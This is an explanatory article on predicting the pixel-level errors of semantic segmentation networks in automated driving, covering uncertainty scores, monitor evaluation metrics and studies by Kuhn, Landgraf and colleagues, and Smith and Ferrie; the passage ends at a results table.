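# Predicting the errors of a perception component, pixel by pixel, in automated driving

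## What a perception component does and what counts as its failure

An automated vehicle depends on neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road. These networks make mistakes, and a wrong description can look as plausible as a right one. Error prediction for perception means estimating, while the vehicle is driving, which parts of the description are wrong. A second process, the monitor, runs beside the network and assigns each pixel or larger region a probability of error. If the probability is high, the vehicle can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to a person. The field draws on computer vision, robotics and safety engineering, and much of the work measures how many real errors a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

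### From camera image to steering command

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into four stages. In sensing, a camera records an image, and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) may add a cloud of points. Perception turns these readings into a description of the scene. Planning chooses a path through the scene, and control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The alternative is a single network that maps images directly to steering angles. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich and the carmaker BMW, Kuhn (2022) prefers separate stages for studying failures because engineers can trace a fault to its source. Kuhn notes that planning software can already generate trajectories that are guaranteed to be safe, but the guarantee holds only if perception has described the surroundings perfectly.

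A perception component is one module of the perception stage, such as an object detector or a semantic segmentation network. In an image of a street where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, an object detector draws a box around each of them. A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a class label, such as road, car or person, and so also yields the outline of the free road surface, which the planner needs. If the network labels the pedestrian's legs as car, the planner receives an outline of the car that is slightly too long and an outline of the pedestrian that is too short.

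Such networks acquire their labels from images that people have annotated by hand. Cityscapes, a widely used collection from German cities, has 5,000 images with 19 classes; the newer A2D2 has over 41,000 images with 38 classes. For each pixel the trained network computes one raw score per class, and a step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With z for the raw score and N for the number of classes, the probability of class c is

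P(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

For a pixel on the pedestrian's leg and a network with only three classes, the calculation might run as follows.

| Class | Raw score | Exponential | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| Car | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Person | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.24 |

The network outputs the class with the largest probability, here car, and that probability is its softmax confidence. The label is wrong, and labels with a confidence of 0.67 are not necessarily right two times in three. If the score for car rose from 3 to 5, the confidence would rise to 0.94, though the pixel would still show a leg. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of this overconfidence to the fast growth of the exponential function. When they fed random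 noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Training also contributes to overconfidence, because the usual loss is smallest when the correct class has a probability of one.

### True and predicted error maps

The true error map of an annotated image has a 1 at each pixel where the network's label differs from the human label and a 0 where they agree. The map is only as accurate as the annotation. If the annotator drew the edge of a car two pixels too wide, the map records errors where the network was right. A predicted error map has the same shape, but its values are estimates between 0 and 1 that the monitor computes without human labels.

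The segmentation network in Kuhn's main experiment reached an accuracy of 94.0% on test images from A2D2, so it mislabeled 6% of the pixels. Those errors could form thin lines along the edges of objects or cover a whole cyclist, and the percentage would be the same. Kuhn also points out that labels for moving classes such as car and bicycle are much more critical than labels for background such as buildings.

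Errors also differ in origin, which affects what a monitor can catch. A bicycle on the roof of a car may cause errors in a network whose training images showed bicycles and cars only separately; more training data would help. Raindrops on the lens destroy information that training cannot restore. An animal on the road is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data) for a network trained without animals. A monitor trained on a network's recorded mistakes can have examples of the roof-mounted bicycle and the wet lens, but not of objects that nobody recorded. The methods Kuhn proposes in the dissertation do not cover detecting such objects.

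### Component-level and system-level failure

Every wrong pixel is a component-level failure because one module has produced a wrong output, whatever the car then does. A system-level failure is a state in which the vehicle as a whole cannot drive safely. Test fleets often record it as a disengagement, which is when the system or a safety driver ends automated driving. A crash is certain evidence of a system-level failure, but Kuhn observes that the car was probably already driving unsafely some time before it.

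A perception component can fail without causing the driving system to fail. For example, the network might label the upper floors of a building as vegetation. Thousands of pixels are then wrong, but neither class is road, so the planner chooses the same path and speed.

A driving model can also fail without a perception error. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to compute steering and speed directly from video of Swiss roads. They counted a failure whenever the output differed too much from what the human driver had done, with the strictest limits set at 5 degrees of steering angle or 2 km/h. The model failed more often at intersections, which they attributed largely to the lack of a route planner. Even a flawless segmentation of the junction would not have told the model where the driver was heading. Their definition only approximates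 danger, since a car can differ from a person by a few degrees and still drive safely.

How dangerous a perception error is depends a good deal on where it occurs, so some researchers include location in their definition of an error. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe a monitor for a lidar object detector. They count a missed road user as an error only if it is within 50 metres ahead of the car and within 5.5 metres of the car's centre line. Most pixel-level studies have no such filter and give a wrong pixel on a distant façade the same weight as one on a child.

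### Why a second process is wanted

Nobody has annotated the images a car records on the road, so the true error map cannot be computed there. Yatbaz and colleagues call the resulting failures silent. A detector can miss a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle and still output a convincing list of everything else, so the planner receives no sign that anything is missing. Early warning matters most when a person has to take over. Kuhn cites a driving-simulator study in which people who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

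A monitor can detect that a label is wrong without being able to determine the right one. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) give this as their main answer to the objection that designers could have built the same knowledge into the network and avoided the mistake. With 38 classes, ruling out "car" leaves 37 candidates for a single pixel, and a whole image has vastly more possible labellings. This answer still holds for segmentation, but it is weak for yes-or-no questions, where ruling out one answer reveals the other. For those, Zhang and colleagues say the monitor's job is instead to identify images on which the response should not be trusted. They also argue that a monitor can use information the network ignores, such as the overall look of the image when the network classifies small patches. That argument is weaker now because modern segmentation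 networks combine detail with wide context.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor produces a risk score for each pixel. A designer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every pixel whose score is above it. Recall is the share of wrong pixels that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of correct pixels that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but normally lowers precision.

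An image might have 1,000,000 pixels, 6% of them wrong, and a monitor might catch 95% of the errors while also flagging 20% of the correct pixels.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixels | 57,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Correct pixels | 188,000 | 752,000 | 940,000 |
| All pixels | 245,000 | 755,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 57,000 divided by 245,000, or about 23%, so more than three flags in four are false. The flags cover almost a quarter of the image. Plain accuracy, the share of pixels the monitor correctly classifies as right or wrong, would be a poor guide here because this monitor scores 80.9%, while one that never flagged anything would score 94%.

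FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the errors, so in this example it is 20%. Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so readers have to check. Work on out-of-distribution images, such as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counts the familiar images as positives, and *Average of Pruning* (2023) applies the same convention to misclassified examples. FPR95 is then a miss rate, the share of errors that go undetected when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct outputs.

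Two further measures don't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. If the scores of wrong and correct pixels follow two bell curves of equal width, the monitor in the example has an AUROC of about 0.96. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate anything above 0.90 as "Excellent" on a rough scale that they call debatable.

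A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and a precision of 23% because AUROC is based on comparing one wrong pixel with one correct pixel and does not depend on how many there are of each. In the image, correct pixels outnumber wrong ones by almost 16 to 1, so if the monitor flags even a modest fraction of the correct pixels, these false alarms outnumber the real errors it flags. If half the pixels were wrong, the same monitor, with the same AUROC and FPR95, would have a precision of 83%.

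AUPR-Error does depend on the proportion of wrong pixels. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, with wrong pixels as the class to be detected. A random monitor's score equals the proportion of wrong pixels, here 0.06. The two bell curves give about 0.74, but this area averages precision over all levels of recall, and precision drops sharply at high recall. A designer who needs to catch 95% of the errors still has to accept a precision of 23%.

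Comparisons between networks need even more care. Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to detect the mistakes of classifiers on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

| Dataset | Share of outputs wrong | AUROC | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 93% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 87% | 62% |

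CIFAR-100 has the worst AUROC and the best AUPR-Error, mainly because its classifier makes many more mistakes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that AUPR can rise either because error detection improved or because the underlying model got worse. Many researchers still prefer AUPR when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, refuted the claim that it is generally superior in such cases, and showed that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more frequent. By the same reasoning, AUPR in a street scene could rise more when a monitor improves on classes with many errors than when it improves on a class with few, even if that class were people. Neither AUROC nor AUPR can replace the counts at the threshold the vehicle would use.

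### From robots in mines to single pixels

The idea of a machine that assesses its own reliability came into driving from robotics. Morris's 2007 thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, developed software that models and monitors a robot's own computational state, for robots in mines and tunnels. Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to vision in 2014. Their method, ALERT, used general features of an image, such as colour and texture, to predict a single score for how well a given vision system would do on it. For semantic segmentation, it predicted the share of pixels labelled correctly. A system's own confidence often predicted failure better than ALERT did, but adding the two together worked better than either alone. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network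 and tested the monitor on a drone in a forest. When the risk score passed 0.5, the drone moved without rotating for three seconds to get better images. It flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. The test flights had no ground truth, so one cannot tell from the distance how many of the alarms were unnecessary.

Hecker and colleagues applied the approach to cars in 2018, using a monitor to warn of failures in the next two seconds. They trained the driving model and the monitor on separate data, because a model performs too well on its own training images to show how it fails on new ones. With a person driving 10% of the time, handovers based on the monitor's warnings improved on handovers at regular intervals by 6.9% under the strictest definition of failure and by 52.5% under the loosest. Meanwhile, failure scores were becoming more local. *IVOA* (2019) argues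 for training a second model to predict failures in a robot's obstacle detection, and *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes the move from judging an output as a whole to estimating the probability of error for a region of the sensor data.

Work on predicting errors at single pixels increased from about 2018. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a small extra network to estimate the probability that a classifier gives to the true class, a quantity known only where labels exist. On CamVid, a set of road scenes, this produced small gains over plain softmax confidence, raising AUPR-Error from 48.5% to 50.5% and AUROC from 84.4% to 85.0%. Kuhn later trained a monitor directly on true error maps.

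Introspection is still an active method, and it still raises many false alarms. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues published in 2026 scores each lidar frame using the detector's internal activations over several frames. Its AUROC is 0.704. At 95% recall, it flags 75.9% of the frames without a relevant miss, compared with 81.8% for a version that uses one frame at a time. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss, so at that threshold the monitor would catch about 870 of them and raise about 3,870 false alarms. Roughly 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

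## Reading errors from the network's own uncertainty: two comparisons from 2026

A monitor can use the segmentation network's own outputs instead of a separate network. The segmentation network already computes a probability for every class at every pixel, and engineers can turn these probabilities into a risk score with almost no extra computation. They can also run the network several times with small changes and measure how much its outputs vary. Two comparisons from 2026 tested such scores on street scenes. Both found methods that beat the plain network in some conditions, as well as conditions in which the extra computation helped little or not at all.

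### Scores from a single output

The simplest risk score is one minus the softmax confidence. The pixel on the pedestrian's leg in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.09 for road, 0.67 for car and 0.24 for person, so its risk score is 0.33. This score ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes all of them into account:

H(p) = −[p_1 ln(p_1) + p_2 ln(p_2) + … + p_N ln(p_N)]

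Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln(N), when all N classes are equally likely. With three classes the maximum is 1.10, and the leg has an entropy of 0.83. Two pixels with the same confidence of 0.5 can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

Evidential networks change the output itself. For each class c, the network computes a non-negative number e_c, called evidence. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, convert the evidence into class probabilities and a total uncertainty u:

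α_c = e_c + 1

S = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_N

p_c = α_c / S

u = N / S

With three classes and no evidence for any of them, S is 3, each probability is one third and u is 1. If the network assigns evidence of 9 to car, 9 to person and none to road, S is 21 and u falls to 0.14, even though car and person each have a probability of 0.48. In principle, one pass through the network can therefore distinguish a pixel with conflicting evidence from a pixel with none. During training, a penalty reduces the evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

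### Scores from several outputs

Dropout disables a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, so running the same image through the network ten times produces ten slightly different outputs.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Landgraf and colleagues note that many researchers regard deep ensembles as the gold standard, but each added network requires more computing resources. They therefore used a Deep Sub-Ensemble, in which a single encoder (the part that extracts features from the image) feeds ten decoders (the parts that turn features into labels). Test-time augmentation alters the image instead of the network. The software flips or rescales the image, runs the network on each version and reverses the change so that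 the pixels line up again.

The arithmetic afterwards is the same for all three methods. With T outputs, the mean probability of class c is

m_c = [p_c(1) + p_c(2) + … + p_c(T)] / T

The class with the largest mean becomes the label, and the entropy of the mean, H(m), is called the predictive entropy.

Predictive entropy combines two sources of uncertainty. Noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) affects a pixel on the blurred line between a coat and a parked car, where more training images would not settle the label. Ignorance in the model (epistemic uncertainty) arises where the training data had too few similar examples, so that networks trained slightly differently fill the gap in different ways. Mutual information estimates the ignorance by subtracting the average entropy of the single outputs from the entropy of their mean:

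I = H(m) − [H(p(1)) + H(p(2)) + … + H(p(T))] / T

Suppose an ensemble of three networks labels two pixels that both show a pedestrian. The table gives the probabilities in the order road, car, person.

| Pixel | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.07, 0.53, 0.40 |
| Coat | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 |

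On the leg, the networks disagree. The entropy of the mean is 0.882. The three networks' own entropies are 0.518, 0.613 and 0.898, which average 0.676, so the mutual information is 0.206. On the coat, all three networks give a high probability to car. The entropy of the mean is 0.155 and the mutual information is below 0.002.

The ensemble labels both pixels car, and both labels are wrong. A monitor would flag the leg at most reasonable thresholds but miss the error on the coat. Calculating the uncertainty score with a different formula would not help, because a real car pixel with the same nine probabilities would get the same score as the coat. Adding networks helps only if some of them give different predictions, and networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes. A monitor trained on recorded mistakes can use information other than the network's probabilities, which is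 the main reason to consider it as an alternative to dropout and ensembles.

Mutual information also misses some errors. If all three networks give a boundary pixel a probability of 0.02 for road and 0.49 each for car and person, the label will be wrong about half the time. The entropy is 0.78, but the mutual information is zero because the networks agree.

### Four methods on the same network

Landgraf and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built their test network from the encoder of SAM2 (Segment Anything Model 2) and a decoder called the Dense Prediction Transformer. SAM2 is a foundation model, trained on a very large, general collection of images before being adapted to a particular task. The team trained the combined network further on Cityscapes and tested it on 500 validation images. They used the smallest version of the encoder to save computation, and they report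 that the trends held with larger versions.

They measured segmentation quality as mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area where the prediction and the human label overlap, divided by the area that either covers. The results are then averaged over the classes. They called a pixel uncertain if its predictive entropy was above the median for its image. The table uses the paper's abbreviations.

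| Method | mIoU | Share of wrong pixels marked uncertain | Share of "certain" pixels that were wrong | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6% | 76.2% | 7.4% | 59 ms |
| Test-Time Augmentation (TTA) | 76.8% | 81.3% | 5.7% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo Dropout (MCD), 10 passes | 76.1% | 80.2% | 6.5% | 656 ms |
| Deep Sub-Ensemble (DSE), 10 decoders | 74.4% | 91.7% | 3.1% | 315 ms |
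| Evidential Deep Learning (EDL) | 70.8% | 51.1% | 15.6% | 73 ms |

A threshold at the median marks half of every image as uncertain, whatever the method. Random scores would therefore catch about 50% of the wrong pixels, and the evidential network barely did better. That may be due to how the team adapted the evidential method as much as to the method itself. They had to give the evidence its own output head because accuracy collapsed with a shared one. They also scored every method by predictive entropy, so the result does not test the uncertainty u.

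The same caveat applies to the sub-ensemble's 92% recall, which comes from flagging half the image. The two error columns together imply that nearly a fifth of its pixels counted as wrong and that about one flag in three was correct. On a network that mislabels 6% of its pixels, as Kuhn's did, the same recall would mean one correct flag in nine. A planner could not use such a map directly. The median threshold is useful for comparing methods, but a vehicle would need a much stricter one.

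The sub-ensemble clearly does better in the table. The half of the image that it passes as certain contains fewer than half as many errors as the plain network's, 3.1% against 7.4%. So although it segments slightly worse, its advantage does not seem to come merely from making more errors that are easy to predict.

The sub-ensemble and dropout both take longer than the plain network. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres while the plain network processes one image on the study's data-centre graphics processor, 4.4 metres during the sub-ensemble's computation, and 9.1 metres during ten dropout passes. Dropout takes longest because it runs the whole network ten times, while the sub-ensemble runs its large encoder once. Despite the extra time, dropout catches only four percentage points more of the errors than the plain network does.

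The sub-ensemble's lead narrowed on Cityscapes images with artificial rain and fog, where the plain network's mIoU fell to 46.7% and 54.0%, respectively.

| Share of wrong pixels marked uncertain | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.1% |
| Test-Time Augmentation | 81.3% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Monte Carlo Dropout | 80.2% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
| Deep Sub-Ensemble | 91.7% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
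| Evidential Deep Learning | 51.1% | 75.1% | 67.1% |

The sub-ensemble leads the plain network by 15.6 points on clear images but by only 2.3 in rain. Dropout does worse than the plain network in rain, as does augmentation in fog. On a set of indoor photographs, the plain network has the best score. These results would have been hard to predict from clear street scenes alone.

In the study's example images from Cityscapes, the maps of wrong pixels look much alike for all five versions of the network. This similarity was judged by eye, without a count, and may arise because every version starts from the same SAM2 encoder. The ten decoders of the sub-ensemble share a single encoder even at run time, so none of them can use information that the encoder discards. A full deep ensemble might share fewer errors, but neither of the 2026 comparisons included one.

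### Calibration and ranking

Papers on uncertainty often report calibration next to error detection, and readers can easily take one for the other. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that of all the pixels it labels with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the pixels into B bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights it by the number of pixels n_b in the bin out of n in total:

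ECE = (n_1/n) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_B/n) × |acc_B − conf_B|

A network can have a perfect ECE and still be useless as a monitor. If it labels 94% of pixels correctly and gives every pixel a confidence of 94%, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the wrong pixels have the same score as the correct ones. Conversely, halving all the confidences of a calibrated network with 94% accuracy raises its ECE to 47% but doesn't change its AUROC or FPR95, because the order of the pixels stays the same.

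In practice, a network with a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) can miss more of its own errors. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) lists several measures for each entry in a competition for segmentation networks on difficult street scenes. Its "FPR@95" counts correct pixels as the positives, so it is the share of wrong pixels accepted as correct when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. A network built on DeiT III, an image model with comparatively modest pre-training, had an ECE of 1.7% and missed 54.2% of its wrong pixels. An entry named Ensemble C had an ECE of 52.7% but missed only 34.7%.

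If the ranking is good, an engineer can correct poor calibration by using labelled images to learn a curve that maps each score to the observed error rate. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so it can't correct a poor ranking. Calibration still matters wherever a planner or a safety argument uses the score as a probability. It also varies with conditions. The plain network in the Karlsruhe study had an ECE of 0.95% on clear images and 5.1% in artificial rain. ECE averages over pixels, so road and buildings dominate it, and a network could be badly overconfident about pedestrians with hardly any effect on its ECE.

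### U-SEG: 39 ways of producing a score

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, varied many more factors across 39 configurations. One is the plain network, and the other 38 use three to ten dropout passes, flipped or rescaled copies of the image, up to five earlier video frames, or some combination of these, with at most 20 outputs per image. To use an earlier frame, the software estimates how each pixel has moved and shifts the old output to match the current image.

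They ran the configurations on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of computer-generated street scenes, and also tested networks trained on one dataset with images from the other. They used three encoders, or backbones: ResNet50, an older convolutional network; Swin-B, a newer transformer; and DINOv2, a foundation model. The decoder was always Mask2Former. The tests covered both semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side.

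Smith and Ferrie use "failure detection" to mean finding images with poor segmentations. They combine the uncertainties of all pixels in an image into one score and test whether images with high scores are segmented poorly. This test cannot show whether the uncertain pixels are the mislabeled ones, because an image could score high from thousands of harmless boundary pixels while the pixels of a mislabeled child have low uncertainty.

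Failure detection is scored by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The evaluator sorts the images by confidence, keeps the most confident share (the coverage) and averages their risk, which is one minus the overlap between predicted and human labels. If four images have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the confidence scores put them in the right order, the average risk is 0.10 with one image kept, 0.15 with two, 0.20 with three and 0.30 with all four. The area, which is the mean of these four values, is about 0.19. With the order reversed, it is about 0.43.

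AURC also improves when a network makes fewer errors. A network with a risk of 0.15 on every image would score 0.15, better than the perfect ranking above, although its confidence scores could not separate good images from bad ones. Smith and Ferrie consider this an advantage, since users want both accurate segmentation and good failure detection. However, a method can score worse on AURC because sampling damaged its segmentation, and they observed that failure detection and segmentation quality largely improved and worsened together.

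For panoptic failure detection, the plain network was good enough, and some sampling methods did worse. For semantic segmentation, test-time augmentation was simple and effective, and adding dropout or earlier frames to it usually brought no further gain. Using more earlier frames made failure detection worse, probably because alignment errors accumulated. Combining methods helped most with calibration in semantic segmentation. Sampling also improved recognition of images with unfamiliar objects by double-digit percentages. Using earlier frames worked especially well for this, partly because the experimenters had inserted the objects only into the current frame.

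For each configuration, Smith and Ferrie report the best of several uncertainty measures. They could choose from eleven measures for the sampling methods but only six for the plain network, because measures such as mutual information need several outputs. The plain network's result is therefore stronger than it looks. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results also makes all the figures somewhat optimistic for an engineer who must choose one beforehand.

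The best measure depended on the task, much as the arithmetic for the boundary pixel would suggest. Mutual information was clearly best for detecting unfamiliar objects, where the problem is the network's ignorance. Predictive entropy was best for panoptic failure detection. For semantic failure detection, the average entropy of the individual outputs tied for best with an ad hoc combination of class and mask scores. That average is the part of predictive entropy that reflects noise, which fits the idea that many ordinary errors occur at boundaries and in other ambiguous places.

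The two comparisons conflict less than their main results suggest. The largest gain in the Karlsruhe study was for single pixels and came from the sub-ensemble, which U-SEG did not test. Both studies found that augmentation was useful in most conditions and that rankings changed with the data. Their conclusions about dropout differ. Landgraf and colleagues concluded that it often does worse than the plain network despite taking the longest to run, whereas Smith and Ferrie count it among the methods that can give useful estimates under many conditions.

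### Do foundation models know their errors better?

Smith and Ferrie expected DINOv2 to do well because networks built on it had dominated the BRAVO challenge. In their experiments, it often did no better than the other backbones, and it was not especially robust when they changed the dataset.

BRAVO tests networks on six sets of images, which include real fog, night, rain and snow, artificial raindrops and lens flare, and objects of unknown classes. The 2024 edition drew nearly 100 submissions. In the track that allowed training on Cityscapes alone, the entry described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) used DINOv2 with only a single linear layer as the decoder. It scored 77.9 on an index that combines segmentation, confidence and the detection of unknown objects, while the best entry from another team scored 67.8. The UNCV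 Workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* page announced a 2025 edition with the same six test sets and a new track for synthetic training data, but it lists no results, so the 2024 ranking remains the reference.

Training problems probably explain part of the contradiction. In U-SEG, the DINOv2 network reached an mIoU of 75.2% on Cityscapes, below the 77.4% of the much older ResNet50. Smith and Ferrie tried longer training, other starting weights and freezing parts of the network, but none of these helped, and they attribute this to the lack of variety in the two driving datasets. However, *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) reports 84.5% for a larger DINOv2 network with a Mask2Former decoder, also trained on Cityscapes. On the BRAVO images, that network reached 78.0%, compared with 69.4% for one based on Swin-L, although the two were almost level on Cityscapes.

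The decoder also affects how well a network's confidence reveals its errors. Kerssies and colleagues tested the largest DINOv2 model with a linear layer and with Mask2Former, the decoder used in U-SEG. The network segmented slightly better with Mask2Former, at 78.2% against 77.6%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct pixels, 63.6% of wrong pixels were also accepted with Mask2Former, compared with 37.6% with the linear layer. They used Mask2Former's confidence scores without modifying them, so a better way of extracting the scores might close some of the gap.

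The contradiction is also smaller than it appears from the BRAVO ranking, at least for ordinary errors. The winner's lead came mainly from images with unknown objects, a separate problem with its own benchmarks. Ensemble C was slightly better than the winner at ranking wrong pixels of known classes, with an AUPR-Error of 47.4% against 40.0% and a miss rate of 34.7% against 38.8%. On the million-pixel image used earlier, with 60,000 wrong pixels, the winner would catch about 36,700 of them at that miss rate and also flag 47,000 correct pixels.

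## A second decoder trained on the first network's mistakes: the Munich study

The networks' probabilities did not reveal the error on the pedestrian's coat, but a monitor trained on earlier mistakes might catch it if some of those mistakes involved similar coats. Kuhn developed such a monitor for segmentation. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) presents the method for single images, and *Pixel-Wise Failure Prediction for Semantic Video Segmentation* (2021), by the same group, extends it to video. Kuhn's 2022 dissertation covers both and gives the most detailed results.

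Kuhn assumed that any segmentation network, however well designed, will make mistakes, and that predicting them is a separate problem. Most researchers at the time estimated a network's uncertainty and treated the estimate as a prediction of failure. Kuhn knew of no method that explicitly predicted segmentation failures pixel by pixel. This overlooks the work of Corbière and colleagues, who had tested a learned monitor on road scenes in 2019. The dissertation itself reviews that work.

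### Building the monitor

Kuhn used DeepLabV3+, a leading segmentation network of the time, with one encoder and one decoder. The monitor is a second decoder on the same encoder, and Kuhn built it in these steps:

1. Train DeepLabV3+ on half of the labelled training images.
2. Run it on the other half and compare its output with the human labels, which gives a true error map for each image.
3. Freeze the encoder, so that further training cannot change it.
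4. Attach a second decoder and train it to reproduce the true error maps. It has only two classes, correct and wrong.
5. On a new image, run the encoder once and then both decoders. The first outputs the class labels. The second outputs a softmax probability for "wrong" at each pixel, and these values form the predicted error map.

The second decoder receives only the encoder's features, not the first decoder's labels or probabilities. It has to identify from those features the kinds of pixels on which the first decoder tends to fail.

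Sharing the encoder saves computation, and in a preliminary test it raised AUROC by 4.8% compared with a monitor that had its own encoder. But if the encoder discards whatever distinguishes the coat from a car, neither decoder can recover it. Corbière and colleagues first trained their monitor on frozen features and then adapted a separate copy of the encoder to the monitor's task, which means running two encoders on the road. A carmaker that buys its segmentation network from a supplier may have no access to the encoder. It could still train a complete second network on images and error maps, but in Kuhn's preliminary experiments such monitors were consistently worse.

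Fewer than 10% of the pixels were wrong, so a decoder could achieve a low training loss by marking nearly everything as correct. Kuhn therefore counted each wrong pixel ten times. With y = 1 for a wrong pixel, y = 0 for a correct one and q for the monitor's output, the loss at a pixel is

L = −[10 × y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

The weighting changes what q means. Suppose that many pixels look the same to the monitor and that a share p of them is wrong. The average loss is then lowest at

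q = 10p / (1 + 9p)

If 6% of these pixels are wrong, the ideal output is 0.39. An output of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of only 9%. The weighting keeps the pixels in the same order, so it does not lower AUPR-Error or AUROC, and Kuhn evaluated only this ranking. But a planner that treated the output q as the probability of an error would greatly overestimate the danger. An engineer could recover the probability with p = q / (10 − 9q), or calibrate the output on labelled images.

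Corbière and colleagues had trained their monitor to predict the probability that the network gives to the true class. For the pixel on the pedestrian's leg, the network gave a probability of 0.67 for car and 0.24 for person, so their target is 0.24. Kuhn's target is 1, because the label is wrong. Corbière and colleagues showed that a label is certainly right if the true class's probability exceeds one half and certainly wrong if it is below one divided by the number of classes. Between those limits, the label can be right or wrong. Their target also varies among correctly labelled pixels, so the monitor can learn from pixels that were nearly mislabelled, which Kuhn's error maps mark simply as correct.

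### Which images should supply the mistakes

Kuhn discussed two ways of collecting errors. One is to run the segmentation network on images held out from its training. Its mistakes on these resemble those it will make on the road, but it has fewer images from which to learn its main task. The other is to reuse its training images, which lets both decoders learn from the whole collection, but the network may have memorised many of the answers. If a network mislabels 2% of the pixels on its training images and 6% on new ones, the monitor would be trained on only a third as many mistakes per image as the network makes on new images.

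Kuhn defended reusing images by arguing that a mistake which survives repeated training on an image is especially likely to recur on a similar one. That seems right, but the network also avoids some mistakes by memorising the training images. It will make those mistakes on new images, and the monitor has no examples of them.

Kuhn chose according to the size of the dataset, keeping the halves of the large A2D2 separate and reusing the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes. The dissertation does not compare the two choices on the same data or measure how much accuracy DeepLabV3+ lost by training on only half of A2D2. Later work at the same university collects errors on held-out images. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) freeze an object detector, run it on a validation set, mark every image in which it missed a labelled object, and train a small network to recognise such images from the detector's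 internal features.

### Results on A2D2

Kuhn trained DeepLabV3+ on about 16,000 images, collected its errors on another 16,000, and used 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. For comparison, Kuhn ran the same network ten times with dropout and trained an ensemble of five networks. In both cases the risk score was the variance of the outputs at each pixel. Kuhn also averaged each of these scores with the introspective monitor's score.

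| Monitor | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.408 |
| Introspection | 0.440 |
| Introspection and dropout | 0.467 |
| Introspection and ensemble | 0.479 |

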